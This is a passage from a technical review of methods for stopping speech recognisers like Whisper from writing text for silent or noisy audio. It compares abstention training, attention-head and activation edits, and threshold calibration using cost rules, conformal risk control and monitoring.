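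TruthRL was much better than a log-probability filter, which takes little compute, at identifying when to abstain, but no better than semantic entropy, a stronger filter. Semantic entropy needs ten extra answers per question, whereas a model trained with TruthRL answers or abstains in the same generation. Abstention training therefore seems to improve the decision, but not beyond what a good external score achieves.

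Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and added a small classifier that reads the model's internal state to decide which answers to withhold. At the same coverage as TruthRL, this combination had an average risk of 26.0%, against 26.9% for TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons across all the reward settings. The average advantage came entirely from Qwen3-8B, the one reasoning model, and TruthRL was slightly ahead on average on the other two. These results better support the claim that separate training matches abstention training than the claim that it beats it.

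This finding has little bearing on silent recordings. The correct output is empty, so the model has no better answer to learn and can improve only by deciding better when to output nothing. The finding applies to speech that is present but hard to make out. For such speech, a more accurate recogniser with a good confidence score may do as well as one trained to say "inaudible", though none of these studies tested this on audio.

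Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide a partial check with another model, Qwen3-14B. Using the rule above with d set to 0.35 and 0.15, they compared reinforcement learning with a selector, a separately trained scorer that decides whether to release the original model's answer. The scores in the table are shifted so that abstaining earns zero, and higher is better.

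| Method | TriviaQA: coverage | TriviaQA: risk | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Best of four reinforcement-learning versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

The selector and the filter judged identical answers, so the selector's whole advantage came from better decisions. Training can therefore improve the decision, at least in a separate component. Each reinforcement-learning run used only 504 questions, and the results varied too much between three random seeds to show whether any version of the training helped. The study also doesn't separate the training's effect on answers from its effect on decisions. The study is consistent with what Zhang and colleagues found but doesn't confirm it.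 On NQ-Open, a question set the selector hadn't trained on, no method did better than never answering.

Reinforcement learning also has trouble with a penalty for answering. It samples several replies to a question and compares each reward with the average of the others. If all the replies are answers, the penalty changes every reward by the same amount and cancels out, as Terven and colleagues point out. The model therefore learns nothing from the penalty until it sometimes abstains.

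That may partly explain why changing the reward for abstaining has so little effect on trained models. Under TruthRL's rewards, raising it from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 should raise the confidence needed for an answer from 25% to 50% and then to 75%. But when Zhang and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B at each setting, it answered 51.7%, 50.6% and 47.0% of one set of questions. A developer can't count on retraining with a different reward to get the coverage they want, whereas with an outside score they only need to change the threshold.

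## Editing the network to suppress fabrication

If only a few components inside Whisper cause it to produce text from noise, a developer could change those and leave the rest alone, which should harm the transcription of real speech less than retraining the whole model. Researchers have tried editing attention heads and hidden states in the decoder, and activations in the encoder. All of these edits reduce fabrication on the measures their developers used, but the evidence that the edited parts cause the fabrication is much weaker.

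### Calming three attention heads

An attention head selects which positions a layer draws information from. In Whisper's decoder, cross-attention heads draw on the audio, while self-attention heads draw only on the text so far. Whisper-large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 decoder layers.

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) switched off the attention heads that share a number across all layers, one number at a time, and ran the model on UrbanSound8K, which contains 8,732 short clips of city sounds. They counted any non-empty transcript as a fabrication. The unmodified model fabricated text for 99.97% of the clips, and for over half of them it wrote only "so".

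Switching off head 1 lowered the fabrication rate by more than 30%, and switching off any of seven other heads lowered it by less. Wang and colleagues describe the remaining 12 as robust to noise because the rate rose when they were switched off. But the unmodified model already fabricated text for all but about three clips, so the rise was at most 0.03 percentage points, which is too small to support that description.

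They then switched off combinations of heads. The error rates are for LibriSpeech, which has a clean test set and a harder one.

| Heads switched off | Fabrication rate | WER, clean | WER, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% | 5.48% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% | 6.07% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% | 4.66% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
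| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% | 21.39% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that three heads account for over 75% of the fabrication, but the heads' effects are not additive, so they can't be divided into shares this way. Switching off heads 1 and 11 together left more fabrication than switching off head 1 alone, and switching off a fourth head as well as the three made everything worse.

Their final method keeps all the heads but retrains heads 1, 6 and 11 on 105 hours of noise and music with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the fabrication rate was 15.51%, and WER had barely changed (2.19% and 4.13%). Outputs longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. This is a very good result for clean English, but the researchers chose both the heads and the number of passes using the same clips on which they measured the 15.51% rate. They also tested no accented or noisy speech,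 where false silence tends to appear first.

When they trained the whole decoder on the same data for three passes, fabrication fell to 0.01% and WER rose to 100%. They take this as a reason to train only the three heads. A simpler explanation is that the data contained no speech, so training never penalised the model for outputting nothing. Borodin and colleagues trained the whole decoder of Whisper small on equal numbers of speech and non-speech clips. The model stopped fabricating on their test clips, and WER rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

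### Shifting the encoder's activations

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, while the model runs. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, sorted non-speech clips by whether Whisper's skip rule would discard the text or let it through. They averaged the encoder's activations for each group and added a multiple of the difference to every new clip:

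v = mean(discarded clips) − mean(clips let through)

h′ = h + αv

This lowered large-v3's fabrication rate only from 86.88% to 82.37%. Changing the features of a sparse autoencoder worked much better. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as laughter or a ringing alarm, so a researcher can change it without affecting the others.

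For Whisper small, the autoencoder turns 768 numbers into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time. Aparin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts from the features whether a non-speech clip will get through. They kept the 25 features with the largest weights (10 for large-v3) and shifted each one:

z′ = z + α × s × (the feature's average value)

Here s is −1 for a feature that predicts fabrication and +1 for one that predicts silence. If a feature that predicts fabrication averages 0.2, an α of 3 lowers it by 0.6 throughout the clip.

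| | Small, unmodified | Small, steered | Large-v3, unmodified | Large-v3, layer 32 | Large-v3, layers 26 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | 72.63% | 14.11% | 86.88% | 29.03% | 27.33% |
| WER, clean English | 3.50% | 4.45% | 2.11% | 2.38% | 3.70% |
| WER, harder English | 10.28% | 11.34% | 4.02% | 4.87% | 7.58% |
| Character error rate, Mandarin | 26.98% | 92.98% | 10.54% | 39.27% | 66.24% |

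The main result for large-v3 comes from steering two layers, but steering the last layer alone suppresses nearly as much fabrication and harms English transcription far less. Neither version is usable for Mandarin. Part of the harm to Mandarin comes from the autoencoder itself. When the researchers rebuilt large-v3's activations without shifting any feature, the Mandarin error rate averaged 21.05% across layers, about twice the normal rate, probably because the autoencoder's training data contained no Chinese speech. They tested only English and Chinese, so the effect on transcription in other languages is unknown.

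These fabrication rates also count clips that pass the skip rule, whether or not the model writes words for them. Steering can therefore lower the rate just by raising the no-speech probability, which doesn't help a developer whose software ignores that score. About 4% of the test clips are also labelled as containing speech, music or human sounds, and silence isn't always the right output for those.

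An independent test of a related method gives reason for caution. Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, had earlier steered Whisper small by shifting 100 features by the same amount each. They reported that the fabrication rate fell from 37% to 11%, while WER rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Borodin and colleagues ran the released autoencoder on their own 630 non-speech clips and counted written words:

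| Steering strength, α | Fabrication rate | WER |
|---|---|---|
| no autoencoder | 96.2% | 3.73% |
| 1 | 94.6% | 3.74% |
| 2 | 95.1% | 61.33% |
| 4 | 48.9% | 188.57% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.00% |

Transcription broke down well before fabrication stopped. At a strength of 4, the model made nearly two errors for every word spoken, and the first setting with no fabrication had a word error rate of 100%.

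The two tests disagree partly because *AudioSAE* counts a clip as fabricated when its no-speech probability is below 0.5, regardless of what the decoder outputs. Borodin and colleagues also fitted their own regression and shifted 128 features. Their result doesn't refute the later steering method, which shifts fewer features and scales each shift to the feature, but that method still needs the same check, with the words in the output counted.

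### Removing a direction from the decoder

*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* describes an edit that removes part of the decoder's hidden state instead of adding to it. The preparation has three steps:

1. Run Whisper on 1,200 clips of environmental sound, and separate those for which it writes text from those it correctly leaves empty.
2. Pair clips from the two groups and subtract one hidden state from the other.
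3. Use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find the few directions that account for most of these differences.

The edit then subtracts whatever part of a new hidden state lies along those directions:

h′ = h − α(hBᵀ)B

Each row of B is one direction. Setting α to 1 removes the hidden state's entire component along each of these directions. For example, if the only direction were the first axis, a hidden state of (5, 2, −1) would become (0, 2, −1). In large-v3, the edit removes four directions from the 1,280-dimensional state at layer 28.

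Removing the directions for every clip makes transcripts of real speech worse, so the researchers added a check. Whisper first transcribes the clip normally, and the program keeps that transcript if the no-speech probability is below 0.05. Otherwise, Whisper transcribes the clip again with the directions removed, and the program returns nothing if the new no-speech probability is above 0.6. Unlike OpenAI's skip rule, this last step discards the text even if Whisper assigned it a high probability.

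These results are for large-v3. ESC-50 and FSD50K are collections of sound recordings, and the ESC-50 clips here are separate from the 1,200 used in preparation.

| | Unmodified | With the gate | On every clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication, ESC-50 | 44.25% | 8.38% | 1.50% |
| Fabrication, UrbanSound8K | 76.08% | 2.74% | 0.87% |
| Fabrication, FSD50K | 21.35% | 1.15% | 0.18% |
| WER, clean | 4.06% | 6.17% | 12.95% |
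| WER, harder | 5.87% | 6.57% | 13.13% |
| Speech clips rejected, clean | 0.04% | 2.86% | 10.50% |
| Speech clips rejected, harder | 0.00% | 1.40% | 11.47% |

The directions also work well on sounds from other collections. However, the share of speech rejected depends on the model. With Whisper medium, the gated version rejected 9.97% of the harder speech clips. Removing directions at two layers of that model suppressed more fabrication but raised the rejection rate to 13.75%.

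An ordinary voice activity detector suppressed fabrication nearly as well without rejecting any speech clips. With WhisperX's detector, the average fabrication rate over the three collections was 5.24%, against 4.09% for the gated edit, and WER was lower than for unmodified Whisper (2.67% and 4.74%). For most developers, the gated edit's 1.15-point advantage wouldn't justify losing up to 2.86% of clear speech.

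The comparison also leaves out the simpler rule of rejecting every clip whose first no-speech probability is 0.05 or higher. The gated edit can reject only clips from that group, so the simpler rule would leave no more fabrication than the edit does, and it needs no second transcription. It would presumably reject more speech, but the researchers tried no threshold below 0.5 on unedited large-v3. The edit's main benefit may be that it keeps speech the simpler rule would reject, but the published figures don't measure that.

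### Does the fault have a location?

Wang and colleagues suppressed fabrication through the decoder's self-attention, and Aparin and colleagues did so through the encoder. The decoder's self-attention and the encoder can't both be the sole source of the fault. To see how much the location matters, Borodin and colleagues trained different parts of Whisper small on the same mixture of speech and non-speech. Before training, the model's word error rate (WER) was 5.11%.

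| Part trained | Weights trained | Steps until fabrication first reached zero | WER at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads, chosen as in *Calm-Whisper* | 590,208 | 50 | 5.78% |
| All layer-normalisation weights | 95,232 | 150 | 7.6% |
| Random weights | 95,232 | 300 | 5.2% |
| Whole model | 242 million | 50 | 5.7% |

Training randomly chosen weights took longer than training the selected heads but raised WER less. Borodin and colleagues repeated the random test nine times on each of the six sizes of Whisper, and no run ended with a fabrication rate above 2%. Weights throughout the network affect whether the end token is the most likely token at the first position, so training can suppress fabrication by changing many different sets of weights.

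The routes differ in their effect on WER. After random training, it ranged from 2.2% to 3.7% for large-v3, but from 3.9% to 63.1% for medium, depending on the learning rate and the weights chosen. So a developer may still have good reason to train one part of the network rather than another, even if the fault isn't there.

The numbering of the heads is also a problem for the idea that three heads are faulty. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 1 in one layer has no special connection with head 1 in the next. Switching off "head 1" disables 32 separate heads, one in each layer, and the three numbers together cover 96 of the decoder's 640. A few of those may matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show which. It also has no control with randomly chosen heads, although 1,140 sets of three numbers are possible. Zolkepli's finding that attention-only adapters learn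 little about staying silent also fits poorly with a fault in attention.

The heads may also be specific to Whisper. Borodin and colleagues screened the decoder heads of two other speech recognisers, Canary-1B and OWSM v3.1, and switched off the eight most promising in each. The fabrication rate fell from 77.5% to 72.9% in Canary and stayed at 100% in OWSM.

In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained probes on large-v3's decoder to tell speech from non-speech, concentrating on non-speech clips that the model had transcribed as words. The probes were right every time from layer 10 to layer 28. The information needed to abstain is therefore available in most of the decoder, but probing can't identify which component fails to use it. Other failures may have a narrower source, since Glazer and colleagues traced repetition loops to specific interactions between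 the encoder and the decoder.

### Why the published rates can't be ranked

It is tempting to line up 15.51% for the retrained heads, 27.33% for steering and 2.74% for projection, and declare projection the winner. The rates for unmodified large-v3 on UrbanSound8K show why that would be a mistake:

| Source | What counts as fabrication | Rate before any edit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | any text | 99.97% |
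| Borodin and colleagues | any letters, on 150 selected clips | 97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | the clip passes the skip rule | 95.98% |
| *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* | text left after the no-speech threshold | 76.08% |

The model and the source of the clips are the same in every row, so most of the 24-point spread comes from the scoring. The projection test starts after a filter has removed the text from many clips, whereas Wang and colleagues used no filter. Dividing each result by its starting rate doesn't make the two comparable, because the clips that still have text after filtering may be harder or easier to suppress than the rest.

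The mix of sounds in a test set can reverse the ranking of two models. In Borodin and colleagues' tests, Canary wrote words for 100% of digitally silent clips and 19% of music clips, while Whisper turbo did so for 25% and 94%. On a test set with nine silent clips for every music clip, Canary would write words for about 92% of clips and turbo for about 32%. With nine music clips for every silent clip, the rates would be about 27% for Canary and 87% for turbo.

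To rank the methods fairly, researchers would have to test them on the same clips with the same scorer and decoding settings, and adjust each one to lose about the same amount of speech. Nobody has yet compared the retrained heads, the later steering method and projection this way. The projection researchers could only copy the published figure for the retrained heads, because Wang and colleagues had not released their model.

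## Setting the threshold and keeping it valid

Nearly every method so far has an adjustable number, such as a detector's threshold, a bias on the null token or a minimum quality score. The best value depends on how much a lost message matters compared with an invented one and on how often the input is silent, both of which can change after release.

### The cheapest cut-off

Suppose a detector gives a probability p that a clip contains no message, and the recogniser writes something whenever it runs. Let f be the cost of a fabrication and d the cost of a false silence. Transcribing the clip costs pf on average, because the text is a fabrication with probability p. Abstaining costs (1 − p)d, because it loses a message with probability 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when

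(1 − p)d < pf, which means p > d ÷ (d + f)

This is a form of Chow's rule, whose general version C. K. Chow published in 1970. If losing a message does four times as much harm as inventing one, the system should abstain only when p is above 0.8. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

A person can also check doubtful clips. If each check costs r and always gives the right answer, checking has the lowest expected cost when p is between r ÷ f and 1 − r ÷ d. With f = 1, d = 4 and r = 0.5, people should check clips between 0.5 and 0.875, and the system should discard those above. With the same f and d, checking never lowers the expected cost once r reaches 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the same rule for two equally costly errors, and notes that a system needs to know only whether p is above or below a threshold, not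 its exact value.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the detector's scores are accurate probabilities, which they rarely are. A developer can avoid this problem by trying each threshold on labelled clips, adding a penalty of f for every fabrication and d for every false silence, and keeping the threshold with the lowest total.

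### When silence is rarer than in the test

Suppose a detector flags 95% of silent clips and wrongly flags 5% of clips with speech. The table shows what happens with 2,000 clips, at f = 1 and d = 4.

| | Half the clips silent | One in twenty silent |
|---|---|---|
| Silent clips flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Speech clips flagged | 50 of 1,000 | 95 of 1,900 |
| Share of flags that are right | 95% | 50% |
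| Cost of transcribing everything | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost of abstaining on every flag | 250 | 385 |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But where silence is rare, abstaining whenever it flags a clip causes nearly four times as much loss as having no detector. A developer who tests on equal numbers of silent and speech clips would not see this.

If π is the share of silent clips in the data that produced the probabilities, and π′ is the share in use, Bayes' rule gives a correction:

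ln(p′ ÷ (1 − p′)) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) + ln(π′ ÷ (1 − π′)) − ln(π ÷ (1 − π))

When the share of inputs that should be declined falls from one half to one in twenty, the log-odds that any given input should be declined fall by 2.94. A flag that was right 95% of the time had log-odds of 2.94, so it is now right 50% of the time, as in the table. A developer can correct for this by subtracting 2.94 from the log-odds of each score, or can leave the scores alone and raise the threshold, in this case from 0.8 to 0.987. If the model declines by outputting a null token, the developer would subtract 2.94 from that token's logit.

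According to Borodin and colleagues, this correction assumes that only the mix of silence and speech changes, not how either sounds, and that the score is a true log-odds. A clinic that starts leaving its recorder on overnight breaks the first assumption, because it records new background noises as well as more silence. The correction also requires the old share of silence, which nobody outside OpenAI knows for Whisper.

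Costs and base rates are interchangeable in this formula. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), Elkan proved a rule for changing the balance of a training set so that an ordinary classifier makes the right decisions when its errors have unequal costs. If half of real clips are silent, for example, training on four speech clips for each silent one should have the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8. Elkan also argued that rebalancing has little effect on some standard kinds of classifier.

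It had a clear effect in the August 2026 experiment described earlier, where the abstain margin of Whisper's retrained end token rose with the log-odds of the silent share in training. The formula assumes a slope of 1, and the table below gives the slopes from 126 training runs. The last column shows the change in margin that each slope predicts when the silent share falls from a half to a tenth. The formula predicts a change of −2.20.

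| Whisper size | Slope | 95% interval | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.96 | 0.41 to 1.50 | −2.11 |
| base | 0.80 | 0.52 to 1.08 | −1.76 |
| small | 1.05 | 0.65 to 1.45 | −2.31 |
| medium | 1.53 | 1.01 to 2.06 | −3.36 |
| turbo | 1.89 | 1.25 to 2.52 | −4.15 |
| large-v3 | 1.69 | 1.18 to 2.21 | −3.71 |
| all sizes | 1.29 | 0.94 to 1.65 | −2.83 |

The pooled interval includes 1, but it is wide, and the results differ between model sizes by more than chance would explain. For turbo, the formula would make only about half the change that the slope implies. The correction therefore gives a reasonable starting threshold, which the developer should check on labelled clips with the new mix.

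### Fixing the coverage or the risk

Some developers can't quantify the harm of each error but know what share of inputs the system has to answer. To get 90% coverage, they can set the threshold so that 10% of recent inputs have no-message scores above it, which requires no labels.

Choosing a threshold to reach a target coverage works less well if many inputs share the same score. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had eleven language models list the facts needed to answer a question and rate their confidence in each. A model answered only if its average rating reached a threshold. On 817 multiple-choice questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered average coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, and raising it to 0.9 lowered coverage to 87.6%. A developer who wanted 91% coverage could not have achieved it with any of the tested thresholds.

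Setting a threshold to meet a fixed risk limit requires labeled data. The developer calculates the risk-coverage curve on held-out examples and chooses the point with the most coverage whose risk is within the limit. The measured risk at that point is usually slightly lower than the true risk, because the developer chose the point for its low risk on that sample. The difference tends to be larger when the sample is small.

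### A guarantee from forty clips

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, corrected for this by adding one imaginary example with the worst possible result. If each example is either an error or not, the threshold has to satisfy

(errors in the sample + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of examples and α is the limit. The developer takes the least cautious threshold that passes.

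For example, suppose a clinic's system abstains on any clip whose no-message score is above the threshold. The clinic wants to lose at most 10% of clips with speech, and has 40 such clips to test with. Their five highest scores are 0.97, 0.91, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.74.

| Threshold | Speech clips lost | Measured rate | Rate with the imaginary clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 4 | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.82 | 3 | 7.5% | 9.8% |
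| 0.97 | 0 | 0.0% | 2.4% |

Based on the measured rate alone, the threshold could be 0.74, but conformal risk control requires 0.82. Even a threshold that loses no clips needs a sample of at least 9 to pass at 10%, and at least 99 to pass at 1%.

The guarantee holds for any detector, but it is an average over both the calibration sample and the new clip, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, so it doesn't ensure that this clinic's rate is below 10%. If many clinics each followed the procedure with their own 40 clips, about 42% would have a true rate above 10%, and the lower rates at the rest would bring the average down. A clinic that wants to be 95% sure that its own rate is below 10% can't lose any of the 40 clips, so it needs a threshold of 0.97.

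The clinic also has 20 silent clips and will accept fabricated text for at most 20% of them. A threshold of 0.82 catches 15 and misses 5, which gives (5 + 1) ÷ 21, or 28.6%. A threshold of 0.74 catches 17 and gives 19.0%. The limit on fabrication therefore requires a threshold below 0.82, but the limit on false silence requires 0.82 or more. The clinic has to relax one of its limits or find a better detector.

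### Limiting errors among the outputs

The proof requires that making the system more cautious never increases the loss. Selective risk breaks this condition, because a stricter threshold can remove more right outputs than wrong ones.

Scoring a right output as 0, a wrong one as 1 and an abstention as α shows the difficulty. The average score is at most α exactly when the selective risk is. A stricter threshold turns some 1s into α, which lowers the average, but it also turns some 0s into α, which raises it. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that for losses of this general kind, the true risk can exceed the limit by almost any amount.

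*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) showed that the excess depends on how much the result changes when one example is removed from the calibration set. A developer can estimate the excess by resampling the data, then lower α by that amount. In a test on photographs with 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimate was 0.006. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and just above it with the correction. Learn-then-Test, an older method that limits the chance of missing the target, withheld more outputs than either. The correction has no full guarantee, because nobody has proved that the resampled estimate is accurate enough.

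*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) avoids this estimate by restricting the threshold to a fixed list of values. The possible excess then shrinks as the calibration set grows and rises only slowly as the list gets longer.

A developer who can accept a limit on errors per input, rather than per output, doesn't need either correction. Withholding an output never adds an error, so the original method applies.

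### One threshold for different groups

These guarantees assume that calibration data and new inputs are exchangeable, which roughly means they could be random draws from the same collection. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may not meet this condition. If the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed, weighting the calibration examples to match can restore the guarantee, as long as each input still has the same correct output.

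Without such a correction, a change in the mix of inputs can make a threshold much less reliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set thresholds for three small language models on science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk. Hard questions made up a third of the calibration set and half of the test set.

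| Model | Trials over the limit, one threshold | Trials over the limit, one per difficulty level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The test is partly circular because the researchers defined hard questions as those on which the model's own confidence was low. When they used another model's confidence instead, a single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, compared with 2% to 7% for separate thresholds.

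The single threshold also failed in 9% to 11% of trials when the mix stayed the same, although the method was supposed to fail in at most 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but a bound of this kind already accounts for sample size. A more likely cause is that they searched 100 thresholds using a bound designed for a single threshold, and then measured the risk on a limited test set.

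The full method arranges the groups in a tree, from all inputs down to the narrowest group. It applies the threshold of an input's narrowest group where possible, and otherwise tries the wider ones. It divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups so that all the limits hold at once. No trial exceeded the limit for Qwen or Llama when the mix stayed the same, but Qwen's coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%.

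Dividing the allowed chance of failure among groups also raises the number of labelled examples each group needs. With one group, 29 outputs without an error are enough to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 10%. With five groups, each is allowed only a 1% chance of failure, so each needs 44 outputs without an error.

In speech recognition, the natural groups are languages, accents and noise levels. With Borodin and colleagues' trained row, false silence was several times as common for accented or noisy speech as for clean speech, a difference that an average could easily hide. Fabrication can be just as uneven. With their multilingual row, Whisper tiny's fabrication rate averaged 3.8% across 15 languages, but nearly all of the remaining fabrication was in Korean, where the rate was 56.7%.

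Setting a threshold for each language works only if the system identifies the language correctly. Whisper small identified the language of two-second clips only 29% of the time on average. Borodin and colleagues raised this to 94% by adjusting the scores of the language tokens, without changing the transcription error rate. Most recognisers don't identify accents, so the only option there may be a single threshold strict enough for the worst-affected group.

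### Abstaining less often

A system can meet its limits and still withhold far more output than necessary. A developer can check for this by running the model in the background on a sample of the inputs it declined and having people review what it would have written.

Şenol made this comparison for the language models. At a threshold of 0.9, each model abstained on about 100 of the 817 questions. With ordinary prompting, the models had answered 69% of those correctly, so the method withheld about 69 right answers to prevent 31 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.2 times as much harm as a missing one.

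The last step, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9, was less worthwhile than the average suggests. It lowered coverage by 6.1 percentage points but wrong answers by only 1.6 points, so the system lost about 2.8 right answers for each error it prevented. If a wrong answer does two and a half times as much harm as a missing one, a threshold of 0.9 is better than answering everything, but 0.8 is better still.

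Some inputs need a second attempt rather than a different threshold. Splitting a long recording into its speech segments recovered words that Whisper turbo had dropped. A second translation model fixed nearly all of the severe errors that Tang and colleagues had flagged in the first model's output.

However, each retry is another chance to fabricate text. If one recogniser outputs text for 5% of silent clips, and a second outputs text for 20% of the clips that the first left empty, together they fabricate text for 24% of silent clips. The developer should retry only where a separate detector finds speech, and should set the thresholds by testing the whole sequence of attempts.

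### Watching the abstention rate

The abstention rate is easy to monitor after release because it needs no labels:

abstention rate = π × share of silent clips caught + (1 − π) × false silence

For the detector above, with one clip in twenty silent, this comes to 9.5%. If it rises to 14%, the share of silent clips may have doubled to one in ten, in which case the system is working as intended. Or a new microphone may have raised the share of speech clips wrongly marked silent from 5% to about 10%. Listening to 50 of the withheld clips would usually settle it, since about 34 would be silent in the first case and about 17 in the second. People should also check a random sample of the outputs, because fabrications that get through don't count as abstentions.

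A system that abstains more often isn't necessarily safer. When Salem and colleagues switched Qwen3-4B to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning but kept the old threshold, abstentions rose from 13% to 33%, and the error rate among the answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A new threshold brought the error rate down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. A more formal wording of the original prompt hardly changed the abstention rate or the error rate.

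Borodin and colleagues advise setting the threshold again after any change in recording conditions, language setting, decoding rules or how the system splits audio. A new version of the model is an equally good reason to do so.

Salem and colleagues measured how many labels this takes when the new inputs come from a different set of questions. With 25 labelled examples, Llama could not answer any questions within the error limit. Coverage rose to 28% with 50 examples, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. The labels also have to be accurate. When the researchers reversed 5% of Qwen's calibration labels, the error rate stayed within the limit, but coverage fell from 85% to 57%.
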